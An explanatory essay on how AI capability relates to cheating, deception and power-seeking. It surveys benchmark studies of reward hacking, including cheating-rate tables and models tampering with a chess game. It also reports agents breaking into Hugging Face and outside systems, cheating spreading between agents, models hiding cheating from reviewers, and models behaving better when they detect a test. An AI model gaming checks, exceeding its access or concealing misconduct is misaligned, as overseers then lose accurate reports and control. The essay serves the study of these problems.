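If developers can train equally capable models to behave very differently, we need to look at how the models they release behave. Researchers can do this much as psychologists study IQ and personality, by scoring many models on general capability, measuring how often each one cheats, deceives or seeks power, and correlating the two. Unlike most personality research, which relies on people's descriptions of themselves, these studies can measure behavior directly. But there are few models to compare, and a handful of companies make most of them.

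### A general capability score

Developers test models on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, as people do on mental tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) scored 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks and put the results on a common scale. It then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most. That sum accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores.

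This works best when every model has taken every benchmark. In practice, newer models get nearly everything right on old benchmarks, and older models get nearly everything wrong on new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore estimate the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models together:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big)$$

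*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ keeps the result between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. For example, on an invented benchmark with *D* = 2 and α = 3, GPT-4o (estimated capability 1.77) would score 33% and GPT-5 (estimated capability 2.65) would score 88%.

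Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It lets us compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. The research group Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes as anchored at 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

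Capability scores agree well. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of .95 between Epoch's index and a measure built from different benchmarks, across 118 model versions. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because almost any test can distinguish a 2024 model from a 2026 one. A single score also hides some specialization. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that used images.

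### Early studies

Perez and colleagues (2022) used language models to write large sets of test questions, then gave the questions to models of different sizes. Larger models more often gave answers that expressed a desire to acquire resources and keep their goals unchanged. Their answers also matched the user's stated opinion more often. The answers about resources and goals are only self-reports, with the same weaknesses as dark triad questionnaires. Larger models may also be better at imitating what people have written about power-hungry machines.

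Pan and colleagues (2023) studied the choices AI agents make in MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventure games with labels that show when an action harms someone, deceives someone or gains power. They found some tension between earning a high score and behaving ethically, and could reduce it by steering the agents toward less harmful actions. This is better evidence about the effect of pursuing rewards than about the effect of being more capable.

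Ren and colleagues correlated their capability score with scores on safety benchmarks. On two tests of how well a model's answers match human preferences, the rank correlations with capability were .79 and .62. The ordinary capability benchmarks correlated .68 with each other on average, so the preference tests were practically capability tests. Ren and colleagues warn that a company could present a more capable model as a safer one, a practice they call safetywashing.

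Tests of moral knowledge have the same problem. A more capable model will usually be better at saying which of two acts is wrong, just as it will be better at chemistry. To learn whether it also behaves better, researchers have to test it in situations where it could gain something by behaving badly.

### How often current models cheat

Much of the recent work does this by measuring reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, covers 20 models in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

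| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
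| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

At first sight, more capable models cheat less. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon are among the strongest public models, and all three cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. At two of the companies, newer models also cheated less than older ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Opus 5, and all of Google's Gemini 4 models cheated much less than 3.8 Flash.

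The differences near the top of the table mean little, because chance could easily change the order of the best few models, though it can't explain the gap between 4.1% and 62.8%. For Claude Opus 5.5, Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Each figure is also an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. Claude Fable's 4.1% could come from consistent cheating in one scenario or occasional cheating in all of them.

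Other tests don't show the same pattern. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found no clear trend between cheating and capability. AISI had models break into simulated computer systems to find a hidden code. It counted a run as cheating if the model broke the rules or went outside the task, for instance by attacking the computer that ran the test.

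All the models AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. According to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. The rates were 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Chance could account for the differences among the three OpenAI models, but their average rate was about four percentage points higher than that of the Claude models. AISI concludes that training techniques substantially affect cheating. That is plausible, but a sample of five models from two companies is too small to rule out a moderate effect of capability.

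In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. The coding company Cursor found that they generally did, except for OpenAI's GPT models. On a benchmark called ImpossibleBench, more capable models also generally cheated more, except for Anthropic's Claude models. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less.

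### Ability and willingness to cheat

The results may conflict partly because capability has opposing effects on cheating. A more capable model can do more tasks honestly, so it has less need to cheat, but it is also better at finding a way to cheat when it gets stuck.

Suppose a model cheats only when it can't do the task honestly. Let *s* be its chance of an honest solution, *f* its chance of finding a shortcut, and *w* its willingness to use a shortcut it has found. Then

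$$\text{cheating rate} = (1 - s) \times f \times w$$

Here are two invented models that are equally willing to cheat:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an honest solution, *s* | 40% | 80% |
| Chance of finding a shortcut, *f* | 30% | 90% |
| Willingness to use it, *w* | 50% | 50% |
| Cheating rate on ordinary tasks | 9% | 9% |
| Cheating rate on impossible tasks | 15% | 45% |

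The two models cheat equally often on ordinary tasks, but the stronger model cheats three times as often as the weaker one on impossible tasks, where *s* is zero. A researcher who used only impossible tasks might conclude that capability makes models dishonest, even though the two models are equally willing to cheat.

ImpossibleBench uses tasks of this kind. Its coding instructions contradict the tests that check the code, so a model that follows the instructions must fail. In a well-known experiment with a similar design, the nonprofit Palisade Research told models to win against a chess program they couldn't beat, as Ward (2026) describes in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly but tampered with the game in 88% of its runs, while the earlier o1-preview tried to tamper with it in 36%. The newer model may have been more willing to cheat, or it may just have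 found sooner that it could edit the file that stored the board.

Gray Swan describes its scenarios as ordinary tasks, so the best models' low misconduct rates could partly reflect how rarely they get stuck. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. To fairly compare models' willingness to cheat, researchers would have to adjust the difficulty so that every model fails about equally often without cheating, and make the shortcut obvious to all of them.

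Even that would miss some cheating, because models also take shortcuts when they might not need to. Cursor used another model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a coding benchmark. The reviewing model judged that Opus had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out in 63% of its successful attempts.

### Developers and release dates

The seven models that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make some of the most capable models. So a low cheating rate could come from high capability or from something these two companies do in training. Combining the companies can even reverse the direction of a relationship, as in this invented example:

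| | Capability of three successive models | Cheating rates |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 150, 155, 160 | 2%, 4%, 6% |
| Company B | 130, 135, 140 | 40%, 42%, 44% |

Within each company, the more capable models cheat more. But across all six models, the correlation between capability and cheating is −.89, because company A has both the more capable models and the stricter training. Michels's combined data on psychopathy and IQ may have had a similar problem.

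OpenAI's record suggests that practices matter a great deal. Rogero reports that in June 2026 the independent evaluator METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on the same software tasks. Five months later, OpenAI released the two GPT-6.2 models, which had cheating rates of about 1% on Gray Swan's test. The tests differ, so we can't measure the change. But the company had a strong reason to work on the problem after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

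Training can also make cheating worse if it rewards shortcuts. Rogero cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3 increasingly favored what the grading program rewarded over what people wanted as training went on.

Capability is also hard to separate from release date. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Graders, safety training and the tasks that companies train on changed over the same years, so if cheating falls from one generation to the next, capability is only one of several possible reasons. A fairer comparison would use large and small models that one company trained in the same way and released at the same time.

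There are also too few models to detect weak relationships. With 20 independent models, a correlation must reach about .44 to be statistically significant. If models from the same company are so alike that the 20 amount to seven independent cases, the threshold is about .75. In people, intelligence correlates only about .11 with dominance, and psychologists needed thousands of participants to establish that. A correlation of that size between capability and cheating could exist in AI models without being detectable.

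### Awareness of tests and the influence of other agents

A model that detects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Suppose two models would each cheat in 20% of real tasks but never cheat when they detect a test. If the weaker model detects half of its tests and the stronger one detects 90%, the weaker will cheat in 10% of its tests and the stronger in 2%. The stronger model's measured cheating rate would be a fifth of the weaker one's, even though their rates in real tasks are the same. Gray Swan keeps its tasks private so that they stay out of training data, but a model can still detect that a situation looks artificial.

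Recognizing a test can also lead a model to cheat more. Rogero writes that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the benchmark it was taking and then searched for the answers. It succeeded in two runs and failed in 16.

Models' own accounts of whether they cheated are unreliable. In AISI's tests, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning. AISI therefore used another model to review each run and treats the resulting figures as minimums. NIST, the American standards agency, similarly says that its counts show the cheating its review tool detected. If more capable models hide their cheating better, these tools will make them look more honest than they are.

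A model's cheating rate also depends heavily on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat.

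The effect carried over to a new problem where agents had no teammates' work to copy. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbor and 2% for the rest. This 42-point gap is almost as wide as the one between Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 on Gray Swan's test. A company that picks a model because it rarely cheats alone may get quite different behavior from a large team of the same model.

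Instructions not to cheat can have little effect. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer had probably intended.

### Motives and consequences

Cheating differs from seeking power, though an agent may gain access or control in order to cheat. METR's investigators concluded in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, so gaining access was a means to another goal.

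How consistently a model pursues its goals also matters. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that larger models had more coherent preferences. For example, a coherent model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Coherent preferences can still be kind. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues (2026) studied models' mistakes. The longer models reasoned and acted, the more their failures varied at random between attempts, and in several settings larger models were more erratic than smaller ones. A model may therefore choose coherently between pairs of outcomes and still fail to pursue any one goal steadily through a long task.

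Cheating rates don't measure how much damage a model does when it cheats. Rogero finds clearer evidence for more sophisticated cheating by more capable models than for more frequent cheating. Early systems circled a virtual racecourse collecting bonus points, while agents in 2026 have attacked other companies' computers. If a new model cheats half as often as the old one but does ten times the damage each time, the expected damage is five times as great.

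AISI found an example by accident when it set up one of its hacking tests wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a way to cheat, then wrote a program and ran it on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation system. The attempt set off a security alert and did no harm, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system. A weaker model might have had the same tendency to cheat but lacked the skill to make this attempt.
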